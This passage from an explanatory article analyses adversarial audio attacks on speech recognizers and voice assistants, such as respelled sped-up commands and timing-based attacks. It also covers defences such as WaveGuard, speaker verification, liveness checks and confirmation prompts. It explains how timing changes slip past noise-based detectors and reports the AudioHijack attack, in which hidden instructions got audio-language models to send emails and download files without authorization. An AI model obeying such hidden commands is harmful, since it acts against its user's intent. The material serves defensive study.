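Training the recognizer to transcribe "rode Cass" correctly could help against CommanderGabble. The developers would probably have to include phrases like that in the training data. If they sped up only ordinary commands, the recognizer might learn to transcribe any blurred sound resembling "broadcast" as "broadcast", which is what the attacker wants.

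Training on examples of the attack has worked fairly well against added noise. Nafez and colleagues trained fine-tuned recognizers on recordings designed to fool the public model and made other changes, which together cut the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. That is still well above the 16.4% on clean recordings before the defence.

Making recognizers better at fast speech could also make attacks easier. Plain commands played at high speed mostly fail today, which is why CommanderGabble respells them. At 16 syllables per second, even young listeners understand fewer than half the words. If a recognizer reliably recognized speech at that rate, an attacker could play "unlock the door" very fast without respelling it. An assistant should therefore probably treat unusually fast speech as suspicious even when it recognizes every word.

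### Defences against added noise

Most work on defending recognizers concerns faint noise added to a recording. One example is *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), which makes a slightly altered copy of the incoming audio, for instance by reducing it to mel-band energies and rebuilding the sound, then compares the recognizer's transcripts of the two versions. The change should have little effect on the transcript of an ordinary sentence, but it often disrupts a carefully tuned attack, so the transcript might switch from "Browse to evil dot com" back to "How is the weather?" WaveGuard measures the difference with the character error rate, here the number of letter edits divided by the length of the longer transcript. The rate in this example is 0.72, and WaveGuard raises an alarm when the rate exceeds a set threshold.

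The researchers report that this defence reliably detected recordings from four earlier attacks. When they tested it against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, some of the alterations, including the one based on mel bands, were hard to bypass. Hussain and colleagues illustrate why such tests matter with an earlier defence that compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. It looked effective until later researchers designed attacks that fooled it every time. xRef has not been tested against attackers who fully understand how it works.

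WaveGuard's threat model doesn't cover changes in timing. It assumes that the attack recording x_adv stays close to an original recording x:

δ(x, x_adv) < ε

Here δ is the largest difference between corresponding samples of the two waveforms, and ε is a small limit. If an attacker shortens one segment by 10 milliseconds, everything after it moves 160 samples earlier in a recording with 16,000 samples per second. The later samples no longer line up with the originals, so the measured difference can be very large even if a listener notices nothing. CommanderGabble has no original recording to compare with, because a synthesizer produces the attack phrase from scratch.

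WaveGuard's alterations may also fail to disrupt the attack. Rebuilding a recording from its mel bands can remove faint noise, but a 30-millisecond sound still lasts about 30 milliseconds. If the timing causes the error, the recognizer may make the same error twice, and the matching transcripts would make the recording look harmless. But if a TSMAE recording depends on very fine details, altering it could change the transcript, and WaveGuard would then detect it.

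TSMAE's developers claim that both their untargeted and targeted attacks get past open-source defences. Their online summary doesn't name those defences or give detection rates, so we can't tell whether WaveGuard was one of them or how often the attacks succeeded. The claim is plausible for defences that look for added noise, but it wouldn't be evidence against a defence designed to look at timing.

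A promising variation would be to slow a suspicious recording to a normal pace and transcribe it again. "Broadcast" spoken quickly should still be transcribed as "broadcast", while CommanderGabble's version might turn back into "rode Cass". This would need only one service and might avoid flagging ordinary fast talkers. But slowing a recording can't restore detail that compression has removed, and no published study seems to have tested this on either attack.

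### Checking the speaker and confirming the command

Some defences, such as speaker verification, don't depend on the transcript. Speaker verification checks whether the voice belongs to an authorized user, so it should stop a command read by one of Google's synthesized voices, but it would also stop guests from using the device. Adversarial audio can make speaker recognition accept an impostor, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a detector for such audio in *FraudWhistler*. The tampering with training data that Ye and colleagues demonstrated could also undermine speaker verification. TSMAE starts from an ordinary recording, which could be of the owner's own voice, so speaker verification might not stop it.

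Liveness checks try to tell a person from a loudspeaker, usually by looking for traces that the loudspeaker leaves in the sound. They could stop an attack recording whatever its speed or wording. But attackers can adapt to these checks too. *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (2020) deals with replayed recordings altered to correct for the loudspeaker's effect on frequencies. Liveness checks also can't protect a transcription service that accepts audio files, and they could lock out people who speak through a synthesizer.

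A simpler defence is for the assistant to ask the user to confirm before it unlocks a door or sends money. This limits the harm from any kind of hidden command, including previously unknown ones. The need for it is growing. CyberInsider reported on AudioHijack, a 2026 attack that hides instructions in ordinary audio and got audio-language models (language models that take sound as input) to send emails and download files without authorization. AudioHijack uses nearly imperceptible noise rather than sped-up speech, but a confirmation step could interrupt both kinds of attack.

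A spoken "yes" is weak confirmation, since an attacker could play or disguise that too. Tapping a phone or entering a code would be safer, but few people would put up with doing so every time they turned on a light, so it makes most sense for doors, payments and messages. Even a spoken question would give the owner more time to react and a clearer warning than a burst of gibberish.
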